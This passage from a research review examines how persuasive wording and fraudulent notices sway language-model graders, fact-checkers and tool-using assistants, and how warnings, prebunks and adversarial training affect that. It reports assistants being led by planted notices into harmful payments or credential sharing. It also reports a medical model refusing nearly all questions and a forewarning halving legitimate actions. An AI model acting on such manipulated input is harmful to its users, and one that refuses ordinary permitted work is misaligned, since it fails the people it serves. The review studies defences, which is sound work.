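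The 8% rise, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, is small compared with that grader's ordinary leniency. The model gave the same wrong solutions an average of 3.88 out of 5 without persuasion and 4.19 with it. Results also varied considerably between graders. For GPT-4o, persuasion raised the average score in 14 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set and lowered it in the other 28. The main experiment compared persuasive solutions with bare ones, so it can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of adding any supportive text. This matters because Cai and colleagues found that plain justifications misled their graders as much as persuasive arguments did.

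### Rhetoric as a sign of falsehood

All these tests treat rhetoric as a distraction from the facts. In ordinary texts, it can also help identify falsehoods, because people who spread them tend to use more rhetoric. *PCoT* (2025), a study of disinformation detection, found at least one persuasion technique in 92% of disinformation texts and 72% of credible ones.

A detector that flagged every text containing persuasion would therefore have a hit rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 72%. Its d′ would be about 0.8, and it would be right 60% of the time on an equal mix of the two kinds of text. The presence of persuasion alone is a weak sign. The techniques a text uses, and how it uses them, are probably more informative. Leite and colleagues cite research by Nikolaidis, Piskorski and Stefanovitch in which the mixture of techniques in a text helped classifiers recognise propaganda, conspiracy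 theories and highly partisan writing.

*PCoT* also reports that language models detected disinformation better when their prompts included knowledge about persuasion. The average improvement was 12% on texts in which a model had identified persuasion and about 7% on texts in which it had found none. The gain on the second group suggests that the method also helps in another way, perhaps by making the model analyse the text more carefully.

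Kamali, Romain and colleagues (2024) measured the value of persuasion labels more directly in *Using Persuasive Writing Strategies to Explain and Detect Health Misinformation*. Communication specialists marked the persuasive strategies in 242 health articles, sentence by sentence. The researchers then trained RoBERTa to decide whether the claim behind each article was true. They scored it by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, weights the true and false classes equally, and has a maximum of 1.

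RoBERTa scored 0.80 when given the claim and the article, and 0.87 when given only the specialists' labels. However, the labels may reflect more than style. At least one marks a wrong account of cause and effect, and a specialist can apply it only by judging whether the account is right.

The advantage disappeared when a classifier supplied the labels. RoBERTa scored 0.79 with the claim alone, 0.89 with the claim and the specialists' labels, and 0.65–0.68 with the claim and automatic labels, so inaccurate labels were worse than none. Automatic labels did not hurt GPT-4, which scored 0.90 with the claim and article, with or without them, and 0.93 with the specialists' labels. But the test set had only 49 articles, so the gain from 0.90 to 0.93 amounts to little more than one extra article classified correctly.

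Kamali and colleagues also used a larger set of 200 news claims, each true, false or half true. They had an earlier GPT model identify the persuasive strategies in related articles before classifying each claim. Its F1 score was 55.8%, compared with 48.5% for a standard prompt. The automatic strategy labels were still imperfect, but they seem to have helped here.

These results are compatible with the worse performance in the fact-checking tests. In real articles, rhetoric and falsehood tend to occur together, so using rhetoric as a cue helps a detector. Leite and colleagues removed that correlation by adding the same techniques to true and false claims. A classifier that relied on rhetoric would therefore do well on the articles and badly on the rewritten claims.

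### Medical falsehoods in persuasive frames

Rhetoric can also make a language model more suspicious without any training for that purpose. Omar, Sorin and colleagues reported this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, after a large test of how models handle medical misinformation. Reuters put the number of models at 20 in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), while Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, mentioned nine leading models in *Can Medical AI Lie?*.

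The researchers used three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, health myths from social media, and short fictional cases written by doctors. They asked each model to identify false medical information, then asked again with the falsehood framed using one of ten common fallacies, such as an appeal to emotion or a circular argument.

Models accepted nearly a third of the falsehoods when asked the neutral question, according to HealthManagement's summary of the study, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. Most of the fallacies reduced acceptance or made no significant difference. An appeal to popularity had the largest effect, reducing acceptance to about an eighth. Only an appeal to authority and a "slippery slope" warning of serious consequences raised acceptance overall, and even these made little difference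 on social media myths.

The effect of popularity is hard to reconcile with Leite and colleagues' results, where appeals to popularity got 30% of false FEVER claims and 45% of false FEVEROUS claims past RoBERTa when the classifier had no evidence. The difference may be due to the tasks. Omar and colleagues asked chatbot models to look for errors, so an obvious fallacy attached to a piece of advice may have served as a hint. Leite and colleagues trained their classifiers only to separate true claims from false ones, and their rewrites made the appeal part of the claim itself.

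A model can accept fewer falsehoods without having better judgement. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, all the texts in the study contained fabricated information, so the test could not show whether the frames also made models reject sound advice. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that a medical model called MediPhi refused to answer almost every question and so accepted no falsehoods.

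The type of document made a larger difference than most of the frames. With the neutral question, models accepted 46.1% of the falsehoods in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes in Mount Sinai's statement that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the notes and the Reddit posts contained different falsehoods. Popular myths have often attracted public corrections, which a model may have seen in training, whereas recommendations newly invented by doctors have not. Some of the invented recommendations also sounded harmless, such as drinking cold milk to soothe a bleeding oesophagus.

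Larger models accepted fewer medical falsehoods in this study. According to HealthManagement's summary, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted only 10.6%, according to Dennstädt, and some models with special medical training did much worse. Hwang and colleagues found no reliable advantage for larger models, but they measured how much a score changes when someone adds persuasion. A large model may accept fewer medical falsehoods because it knows more medicine, but it may still be as easily swayed by persuasion as a small one.

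### The age of the models and evidence from deployed systems

The models in these experiments are older than the leading systems of 2026, so their error rates are poor estimates for current models. Leite and colleagues' classifiers date from 2019 to 2024. Hwang and colleagues tested graders from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and the medical study included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Attackers also have better models now. Leite and colleagues generated their rewrites with a seven-billion-parameter model and expect that a more capable one might make some of the weaker techniques effective.

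The experiments also took place outside any working service. Leite and colleagues built their own classifiers and tested them on Wikipedia claims, which may differ from the posts and articles that a real fact-checking system receives. Omar and colleagues used some commercial models through their official interfaces but did not test a hospital's own software. Neither experiment measured how often persuasive wording causes errors in a moderation system in daily use, or whether anyone exploits such errors.

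Tests of consumer chatbots come closer to real use, but they often measure something other than the ability to recognise false or manipulative content. Modi (2026) tested whether six public chatbot services would produce health disinformation on request. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini showed substantial weaknesses. A chatbot that refuses to write a false health story may still fail to recognise one written by someone else.

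## Warnings and examples placed in the prompt

The easiest way to expose a model to manipulation in advance is to describe it in the prompt. This takes only a few sentences, so a developer can try it on any commercial system. If McGuire's theory applies to models, a prompt that gives an example of manipulation and refutes it should protect the model better than one that only warns about it.

Kanaan and colleagues tested this with AI assistants that could take actions. Two language models wrote 196 false notices in the name of fictional organisations. Of these, 79 asked for payments or for credentials such as one-time codes, as ordinary scams do, and 117 gave false information about schedules, locations or procedures. Each notice had a harmless counterpart. In one pair, the false notice says that a university is closing and that students must reapply for financial aid that day, while its counterpart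 opens registration for a volunteer fair.

In each trial, an assistant read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked it to do what the notice required. The assistant had simulated tools for submitting forms, sending payments, messaging contacts and adding calendar events. A trial counted as harmful if the assistant made a complete tool call containing the damaging details.

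Some assistants received a protective message before the notice. The 44-word forewarning said that messages about urgent deadlines, account checks or fees are often fraudulent, and told the assistant to verify such claims through an official channel before acting. The two prebunks had about 200 words each, and each included a misleading example. One example read like a news report. The other read like an instruction to the reader, as the attacks did. The control was an unrelated message as long as the prebunks.

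The table shows how often each model took the harmful action on false notices. The last two columns show how often it took the correct action on genuine ones.

| Model | No message | Unrelated message | Forewarning | Prebunk (report) | Prebunk (instruction) | Genuine, no message | Genuine, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 74% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 87% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
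| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 73% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

Compared with the unrelated message, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models (rounding makes Gemini's drop look like 22). The fifth, Qwen3-14B, acted on nearly every false notice whatever it had read first. For Gemma-2-9B, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by eight points compared with the unrelated message but only four compared with no message, because the unrelated message itself increased them.

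Neither prebunk beat the forewarning in any model, and in Llama both did significantly worse. Matching the example's format to that of the attacks didn't help either.

### What the forewarning cost

The forewarning cut Gemini's rate of harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the rate of legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. If 50 of every 1,000 notices were false, it would prevent 11 harmful actions and about 390 legitimate ones. This trade-off could be worthwhile for bank transfers, but few people would keep an assistant that ignored half of their ordinary requests.

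The forewarning made Gemini more cautious without making its actions more selective. If we count each action as a verdict that the notice is genuine, the rates in the table give a d′ of about 1.8 without a message and 1.4 with the forewarning. Llama and both Gemma models also have a lower d′ with the forewarning. Drops of this size in a single model could be due to chance, and the calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, but these rates don't suggest that the forewarning improved discrimination.

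The test may exaggerate how many actions are lost because of the forewarning. The assistants were warned to verify notices before acting, but none of their tools let them do so. An assistant that followed this advice could only decline or refer the matter back to the user. If the assistants could have checked official sources, they might have taken some of the lost actions after a delay.

A warning can also leave much of an attack's effect in place. Hwang and colleagues gave their mathematics graders prompt instructions intended to counter persuasion. Some of the instructions reduced the bias, but persuasive language still substantially raised the scores of wrong solutions.

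### Whether the examples added anything

Kanaan and colleagues also tested credibility ratings without actions. Three models rated 250 generated narratives and 250 genuine items restating guidance from public agencies. The table shows AUC, which measures how well the ratings separated the two groups. It also shows the shift in the response criterion, where a positive number means more scepticism. Every message with an example used the same warning.

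| Message | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Forewarning | 0.816 (+0.09) | 0.713 (+0.14) | 0.750 (+0.35) |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 (+0.14) | 0.671 (+0.28) | 0.710 (+0.37) |
| Generated example | 0.683 (+0.12) | 0.674 (+0.31) | 0.759 (+0.38) |
| Fact-checked example | 0.827 (−0.02) | 0.675 (−0.28) | 0.707 (+0.04) |
| General call for scepticism | 0.789 (0.00) | 0.672 (−0.04) | 0.821 (+1.36) |

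The generated example and the unrelated message lowered Llama's credibility ratings by about the same amount, and neither changed its AUC by more than 0.002. For Gemma, the generated example reduced AUC, while the forewarning and an example from a fact-checking archive raised it. The full prebunks, which combined a warning, an example and a refutation, made Llama rate the generated narratives as more credible.

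These AUC figures don't measure how well the models separated truth from falsehood. Two annotators checked 150 of the accepted narratives and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The false notices are a better test, and on them the forewarning and both prebunks improved AUC by between 0.02 and 0.20 in all five models. Despite the improvement, Qwen3-14B still acted on almost every false notice.

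The content of the examples made little difference. Narratives that the grader had rejected, mostly because it judged that people wouldn't share them, worked at least as well as those it had accepted. Examples from another topic were not consistently worse than examples from the right one, which suggests that the models weren't learning from what the examples claimed. The exception was an example that nearly copied the test items, and it improved the separation in two of the three models.

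An earlier experiment with twenty handwritten notices compared a forewarning with a worked example, which described a misleading notice about voter registration and named its techniques, procedural confusion and manufactured urgency. The worked example did better only on Gemma-2-27B, which took the harmful action in 23% of trials after the worked example and 44% after the forewarning, while legitimate actions stayed at about 90%. The two messages did about equally well on Gemma-2-9B. Llama took the harmful action more often after the worked example (32%) than after the forewarning (20%).

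The larger experiment didn't include this worked example, so it doesn't show whether the Gemma-2-27B result holds for more notices. Its two prebunks used examples generated by a language model, and each assistant responded only once to each notice under each message. The results are good evidence against those two prebunks but weaker evidence against examples in general, since a shorter message with named techniques might do better.

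### Acting on notices rated untrustworthy

The models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. Without a protective message, they took the harmful action on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini refused every false request for payments or credentials but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, locations and procedures, which it had rated 1.7 on average.

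Two further tests help explain this. In the first, the user forwarded a notice with the necessary details and left the assistant to decide what to do. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and for notices with low ratings, the rate fell from 67% to 27%. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. In the second, the researchers added signs of a scam, such as spelling mistakes and shouted deadlines. The average rating fell by almost one point, but harmful actions fell by less than five percentage points.

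The user's request therefore influenced the assistants more than the apparent credibility of the notice did. An assistant that does what its user explicitly asks, despite a low rating, has not necessarily been fooled by the notice. The scoring also did not distinguish between an assistant that acted silently and one that warned the user as it acted. The logistics notices came from fictional organisations, so the models could not check whether a deadline had really changed.

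This gap doesn't apply directly to a content classifier, which has no user urging it to act. But it matters when a developer uses a model's ratings to predict what an assistant will do, because better ratings may not lead to safer actions.

When the researchers left out the rating question, the average rate of harmful actions rose from 72% to 87%. The increase was 27 percentage points for payments and credentials and 7 points for logistics. Asking for a rating was about as protective as the forewarning, which lowered the average from 72% to 58%. Reminding the assistants of their rating before they acted lowered it to 56%.

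Neither the question nor the reminder contains any information about manipulation. Part of the forewarning's benefit may likewise come from raising the issue of credibility rather than from its information about fraud. The main experiment tested the forewarning and prebunks only alongside the rating question, so it doesn't show how well they would work in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a rating first.

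### Teaching a model the techniques

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a better result from a briefing on persuasion techniques. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted the techniques into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear or authority. The briefing described these groups and how often they occur together. It resembles the newer, technique-based form of inoculation for people.

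GPT-4o-mini then rated 280 short claims about events that happened after its training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the researchers compiled the 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. The briefing raised AUC from 0.68 to about 0.82, while a prompt to consider accuracy did not improve it.

One version of the briefing added a reminder that persuasive language does not prove a claim false. With this version, the model's average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 on a seven-point scale and its rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63, whereas a general increase in suspicion would have lowered both.

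The briefing helped a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when it included the reminder. The briefing alone halved the gap between the model's credibility ratings for true and false claims, from 0.88 to 0.44, because the model lowered its ratings of true claims but not of false ones. It seems to have led the model to treat rhetoric as evidence of falsehood. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96.

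The experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the techniques. Models that received the briefing also had to name the techniques in each claim before rating it, while the others rated it straight away. This extra step could have helped by itself, as the rating question did for Kanaan and colleagues' assistants. One language model wrote all the false claims, so the models being tested may have picked up on its style. Guo and colleagues used only 40 true claims, so they can't say much about how the result would vary with a different set.

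### Analysing intent before classifying

Modzelewski and colleagues tested their intent-based inoculation on much longer texts. In this method, the model first analyses an article for malicious intent, then classifies the article with that analysis and a warning in the prompt.

For this work, the researchers built MALINT, a collection of 1,600 English news articles from about 50 sources. Trained annotators working with professional fact-checkers labelled 584 of the articles as disinformation. They also marked which of five intents each of these served: undermining public institutions, changing political views, undermining international alliances, promoting social antagonism or promoting anti-scientific views. Before discussing their answers, pairs of annotators agreed on credibility for 85% of articles but on intent for only 65%.

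The tests used samples from five English collections: MALINT, ISOT Fake News, CoAID, EUDisinfo and ECTF. CoAID and ECTF concern COVID-19, and ECTF consists of Twitter posts. EUvsDisinfo supplied about 3,000 texts in six other languages. The five models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers compared their method with three standard prompts: a plain request for a verdict, an instruction to think step by step, and DeF-SpeC, which gives more detailed guidance on reasoning. The table shows F1 for detecting disinformation, averaged over models and prompts.

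| Texts | Standard prompts | With intent analysis |
|---|---|---|
| English, all | 0.716 | 0.778 |
| English, articles | 0.731 | 0.805 |
| English, social media posts | 0.686 | 0.720 |
| German | 0.794 | 0.911 |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.828 |
| Estonian | 0.716 | 0.892 |
| French | 0.611 | 0.749 |
| Polish | 0.709 | 0.846 |
| Russian | 0.619 | 0.735 |

The average relative gain was 9% in English (about six points of F1) and 20% in the other languages. The method also helped with articles published after the models' training data ended, so memorized fact-checks can't account for all of the gain.

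On ECTF's posts, however, F1 fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt. Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that short posts give the model too little context to analyse intent. The results may also depend on how well the intents match the material. EUvsDisinfo contains pro-Kremlin propaganda, and the definitions of the five intents given to the model mention portraying NATO as an aggressor. Finding one of these intents in a text from that collection may therefore be almost enough to classify it as disinformation.

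The method adds a warning, a list of intents and a second look at the article together, and the researchers compared it only with prompts that had none of these. Extra reasoning could plausibly explain at least part of the gain. The average improvement was smallest, about four points, over DeF-SpeC, which already guides the model's reasoning in some detail. But the improvement was about eight points over the step-by-step prompt and only about six over the plain one, so extra reasoning does not explain all of it.

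If the intent analysis worked by giving the model information about an article's intent, a correct analysis should lead to better verdicts. The evidence for this is mixed. In 14 of the 25 combinations of model and intent, average F1 was higher when the model had judged the intent correctly, but in ten it was lower. This comparison is hard to interpret because F1 also depends on how much disinformation a group of texts contains, and the texts with wrong intent judgements may have contained more of it.

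A change in the response criterion could also account for some of the improvement. The classifier in the earlier example, which flags 70% of manipulative texts and 10% of honest ones, has an F1 of 0.78 on an equal mix of the two. If it lowers its threshold and flags 90% and 30%, F1 rises to 0.82, although d′ has not changed. A warning that a text may hide malicious intent could well lower a model's threshold in this way. Reporting hit rates and false-alarm rates separately would show whether it did.

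The experiment is therefore good evidence that a structured analysis helps models detect disinformation, especially in long articles. It doesn't test McGuire's idea, because the model never sees a weaker example. To test that, researchers would have to show the model a different, weaker text with its refutation. They would then compare the result with those from the warning alone and from an equally long analysis of something harmless, such as the article's topic.

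### Rewriting the text instead

*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) applies inoculation to the text rather than to the model. In its system, BRIES, a language model identifies persuasion techniques in a text, and a second model rewrites the text to correct the faults while keeping all the information. Other tools estimate how the choice of model and the type of attack affect detection and measures such as sentiment, emotion and moral language.

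The system also includes an attack generator, but the experiments used an existing collection of synthetic persuasive texts. Models detected appeals to authority and fear fairly reliably but often missed red herrings. Adding descriptions of the techniques to the prompt had mixed effects. It raised Llama 3 8B's F1 for whataboutism (answering a criticism with a counter-accusation) from 0.11 to 0.70, but lowered Gemma 2 27B's F1 for false dilemmas from 1.00 to 0.53.

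Rewriting could help a fact-checking system if it removed the rhetoric and left the claim intact. But Volkova and colleagues did not compare a classifier's verdicts on the original and rewritten texts, or test whether people who read the rewrites became harder to persuade. Rewriting also doesn't change the classifier, which would be just as vulnerable to any persuasive text that reached it without a rewrite. The rewriting model could introduce errors too, such as dropping a detail that a fact-checker needs, so a test would have to check that each rewritten claim still deserved its original label.

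## What a weakened example is, and what theory predicts

McGuire thought that exposing people to a persuasive argument would protect them against later persuasion only if the argument was weak. Researchers who train classifiers also speak of weakened examples, but some mean toned-down wording, while others mean fewer examples or less effort put into each one. These choices lead to different predictions about how the classifier will perform against a strong attack, so success with one kind of weak example is poor evidence that another kind will work.

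Milder rhetoric is the closest match to McGuire's idea. To prepare a classifier for the flattering version of the false library claim, a developer could train it on "Our lovely library is open on Sundays", labelled "false". This helps only if what the classifier learns about mild flattery also applies to stronger flattery. If the classifier already labelled the mild sentence correctly, it may learn nothing from the example.

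Raza and colleagues instead leave the falsehood at full strength and add a label and a correction. For a human reader, the correction weakens the attack. But a classifier that outputs only "true" or "false" learns from the label, and the correction is of little use because new texts won't come with one. Removing the corrections from the training data should therefore make little difference, whereas McGuire's theory implies that they matter.

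Raza and colleagues also suggest keeping these falsehoods to a small share of the training data, which makes the dose weak in quantity. Each falsehood may still be as potent as a real attack, so the classifier doesn't have to generalize from weak examples to strong ones. Protection would probably grow with the share and then level off, and ordinary accuracy would probably suffer if the share became too large.

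A one-step alteration is weak because the attacker makes only one round of changes, whereas a strong attacker alters a text repeatedly and keeps whatever works best against the classifier. Tamber and colleagues, for example, trained on one-step alterations but attacked with much longer searches. Such training takes little compute, and it should work if one step exposes roughly the same weaknesses as a long search. Otherwise the classifier may learn to resist only one-step attacks.

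The weak example may also come from a less capable language model than the attacker will use. Protection could then carry over if the attacker's model uses the same techniques more skilfully, but probably not if it uses techniques that the weaker model did not use. It also would not carry over if the classifier had only learned to recognise phrases the weaker model often uses.

### The adversarial training objective

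Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. They worked with images. For text, the objective becomes:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is an original text and y is its correct label. S(x) is the set of rewrites the attacker may use, including x itself, and x′ is one of them. The classifier's parameters are θ. L is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over the texts the classifier will be given. The inner part is the attack, which picks the highest-loss rewrite of each text. The outer part is the training, which adjusts θ to minimize the average of those losses. In practice, the developer alternates between the two.

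If the average worst-case loss is small, few texts can have an allowed rewrite that the classifier mislabels. With two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on any error is at least 0.69, so an average worst-case loss of 0.05 would mean that at most about 7% of texts have such a rewrite in S(x). This assumes that the developer has found the worst rewrites, and a real search may miss some.

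The guarantee holds only within the set. Suppose a developer trains only on the mild rewrites in S(x). The worst loss among these is at most the worst loss over the whole set, and can be far lower. A classifier could have almost no loss on mild rewrites and fail on every strong one. It might generalise to the strong ones, but the objective doesn't require it to. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. It resisted alterations up to the size used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they were slightly larger.

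The kinds of weakness also affect different parts of the formula. Milder rhetoric shrinks S(x). A one-step alteration leaves S(x) unchanged but is a poor way to find the maximum. A weaker generator may have both effects, since it can't produce some rewrites and may choose badly among the rest. A smaller share of manipulative examples gives them less weight in the average. Refutations don't appear in the formula, because it contains only texts and labels.

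For images, researchers usually define the set of allowed alterations by ε, the most that any pixel may change. A common choice is 8/255 of the full brightness range. Every alteration allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so we can meaningfully call the first limit half the second.

Researchers have no agreed measure of a text's rhetorical strength. They could count the persuasion techniques in a rewrite, ask readers how much pressure they feel, or measure how often the rewrite fools a reference classifier. These measures could easily disagree. For example, the rewrites that did the most damage in Leite and colleagues' tests removed names and numbers, and a reader might find them bland rather than forceful.

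*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) defines an attack's strength by how close it comes to the highest loss possible within the limit on changes to the input. That definition would work for text, but it measures how well the attacker searched more than how strong the rhetoric is, and a rewrite that is strong against one classifier may be weak against another. A study claiming that training on weak examples protects against strong ones should at least show that its strong examples do more damage to the classifier before that training.

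### A worked example

Imagine a moderation classifier that gives each text a violation score:

score = 2v − r − 1

The classifier gives each text a score of v − r, where v is 1 if the text breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the amount of rhetoric, from zero upwards. It flags texts that score above zero. Rhetoric has a negative weight, perhaps because most of the emotional texts in the training data were harmless charity appeals. A violating text with r = 0.5 scores 0.5, so the classifier catches it. With r = 2, the same text scores −1, and the classifier misses it.

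Suppose the developer trains the classifier on the mild version, labelled as a violation. Some learning rules, such as that of the perceptron, an early type of classifier, change the weights only after an error. The classifier already flags the mild version, so under such a rule its weights stay the same and the strong version still gets through. Modern classifiers usually still learn from examples they label correctly, but they learn less from them than from errors. With cross-entropy loss, a first update on the strong version would move the weight on rhetoric nearly eight times as far as one on the mild version.

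If the developer trains on violating and honest texts with the same mix of rhetoric levels, rhetoric no longer predicts the label, and training can drive its weight to zero. The score then becomes 2v − 1, which is 1 for every violation and −1 for every honest text, however large r is. Training on mild examples can therefore protect the classifier against rhetoric of any strength.

If the developer instead labels only rhetorical texts as violations, the weight can rise to +1, and the classifier will flag an honest text at r = 2. The table compares the three weights with the rest of the formula unchanged.

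| Weight on rhetoric | Violation, r = 0.5 | Violation, r = 2 | Honest, r = 0.5 | Honest, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (before training) | 0.5, flagged | −1, missed | −1.5, passed | −3, passed |
| 0 (balanced data) | 1, flagged | 1, flagged | −1, passed | −1, passed |
| +1 (rhetoric only in violations) | 1.5, flagged | 3, flagged | −0.5, passed | 1, wrongly flagged |

Only honest texts with strong rhetoric distinguish the last two classifiers, since both pass honest texts with mild rhetoric. Tests with mild rhetoric can also fail to detect incomplete training. If training stopped with a weight of −0.6, the violating text would score 0.7 at r = 0.5 but −0.2 at r = 2, so the classifier would still miss the strong version.

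Real rhetoric varies in more than one way. Suppose the score is 2v − r₁ − r₂ − 1, where r₁ measures flattery and r₂ measures false dichotomies. Balanced training on flattery would remove only the weight on r₁, so a violating text with r₂ = 2 and no flattery would still score −1. In this model, the training protects against stronger flattery but not against a new technique, which falls short of the umbrella protection that McGuire expected.

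A real classifier also has to estimate v from the text, and a rewrite can make that harder. If vague wording lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.4, the score is −0.2 even with no weight on rhetoric. Learning to ignore rhetoric would not solve this problem. It may be common, given how much damage vague rewrites did to the fact-checking classifiers.

### Weak and strong attacks on image classifiers

Image researchers have long trained models on weak attacks and tested them on strong ones. The weak attack is usually the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in one step. The strong attack, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps within the same limit and recalculates the directions at each step.

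Mądry and colleagues found that training networks on a one-step attack with a large limit did not make them resistant to the multi-step attack. The one-step attack produced such a narrow range of altered images that the networks overfitted to them. With a small limit, the one-step attack produced nearly the same alterations as the multi-step attack, so it was a reasonable attack to train on.

Multi-step training worked better at the large limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained this way kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack. But small networks trained on strong attacks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could have made them accurate on unaltered images.

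Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training could work after all if each attack started from a random alteration of the image. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks against a 50-step attack with ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
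| One step from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step 25% longer | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step twice as long | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

With a random start, one-step training gave most of the protection of seven-step training in about 12 minutes instead of 69. But doubling the step size eliminated that protection, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The two networks that scored zero were among the most accurate on ordinary images, so a developer who never ran the strong attack would have seen no sign of the failure.

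Later work suggested that the random start is not a complete fix. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the random start fails when larger alterations are allowed, and attributes its success to making the alterations smaller on average rather than more diverse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

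Other researchers made the training attacks gradually stronger, which sounds more like a course of vaccination. Cai, Du and colleagues began with unaltered images and added steps to the attack whenever the network stopped improving. This alone saved time but did not make the network more robust, because the network lost its resistance to weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. They therefore mixed attacks of every strength used so far into each batch, and rounded pixel values to leave the attacker fewer options. They reported that worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46% to 69%.

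That gain did not hold up well in a later comparison. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) lists the curriculum method at 46.1% against a 20-step attack, nearly the same as the 45.8% for standard multi-step training. The networks and tests differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the later ones give little reason to think that gradually increasing attack strength adds much robustness by itself. Cai, Du and colleagues also acknowledged that their networks might fail against attacks stronger than those used in training.

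Zhang and colleagues proposed "friendly" adversarial training, which stops the multi-step attack when, or shortly after, the image fools the current network. As the network improves, the attack needs more steps to fool it, so the training examples get stronger without a schedule. With the usual limit on how much an image can be altered, this method had 89.3% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 87.3% for standard training, and about the same accuracy under attack. When they doubled the limit in training, accuracy against the 20-step attack rose to 49.9%. The milder attacks therefore mainly protected accuracy on unaltered images, and the extra robustness came with the larger limit.

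Unlike McGuire's weak dose, which should leave the person's belief intact, a friendly example must fool the network or come as close to fooling it as the limit allows. In the worked example, the friendly dose would be r = 1, the smallest amount of rhetoric that gets the violating text past the classifier, so even a learner that updates only on errors would learn from it.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes examples in one-step training that should have increased the loss but reduced it. A few of them appear before the network collapses, which makes them a possible warning sign. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsed network can resist alterations of the size used in training but fail on smaller ones, so protection against a strong dose doesn't necessarily include protection against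 a weak one. After training at 8/255, for example, one network did well against one-step alterations of 6/255 and badly against those of 2/255. Varying the size during training helped prevent this.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a network's accuracy against a ten-step attack falling from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. The network still resisted the one-step attack. Even testing with a three-step attack was misleading, because accuracy against it rose to 86% during the same collapse.

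Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the network's parameters and restores that average when accuracy against the ten-step attack drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented collapse in every run. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, it slightly outperformed the multi-step reference with about half the computation. Training on weak attacks can therefore match training on strong ones, but this version still needs a strong attack to check the network after each pass.

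These results apply only loosely to persuasive text. A rewrite replaces whole phrases, so explanations that depend on the size of a pixel change may not carry over. But a classifier could overfit to a narrow set of rewrites in much the same way.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) used the vaccine metaphor for a diagnostic test. Researchers often build challenge datasets, which contain altered items that models get wrong but people don't. A model may fail on them because its training data lacked such items, or because it can't learn to handle them. To find out which, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a few challenge items, then tested it on new ones and on the original test set. They distinguished three outcomes.

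| Outcome | Challenge items | Original items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy rises to about the original level | No loss | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Little or no change | No loss | The model can't adapt to the challenge |
| 3 | Accuracy may rise | Accuracy falls | The challenge items differ systematically from the originals, perhaps in a way that offers a shortcut |

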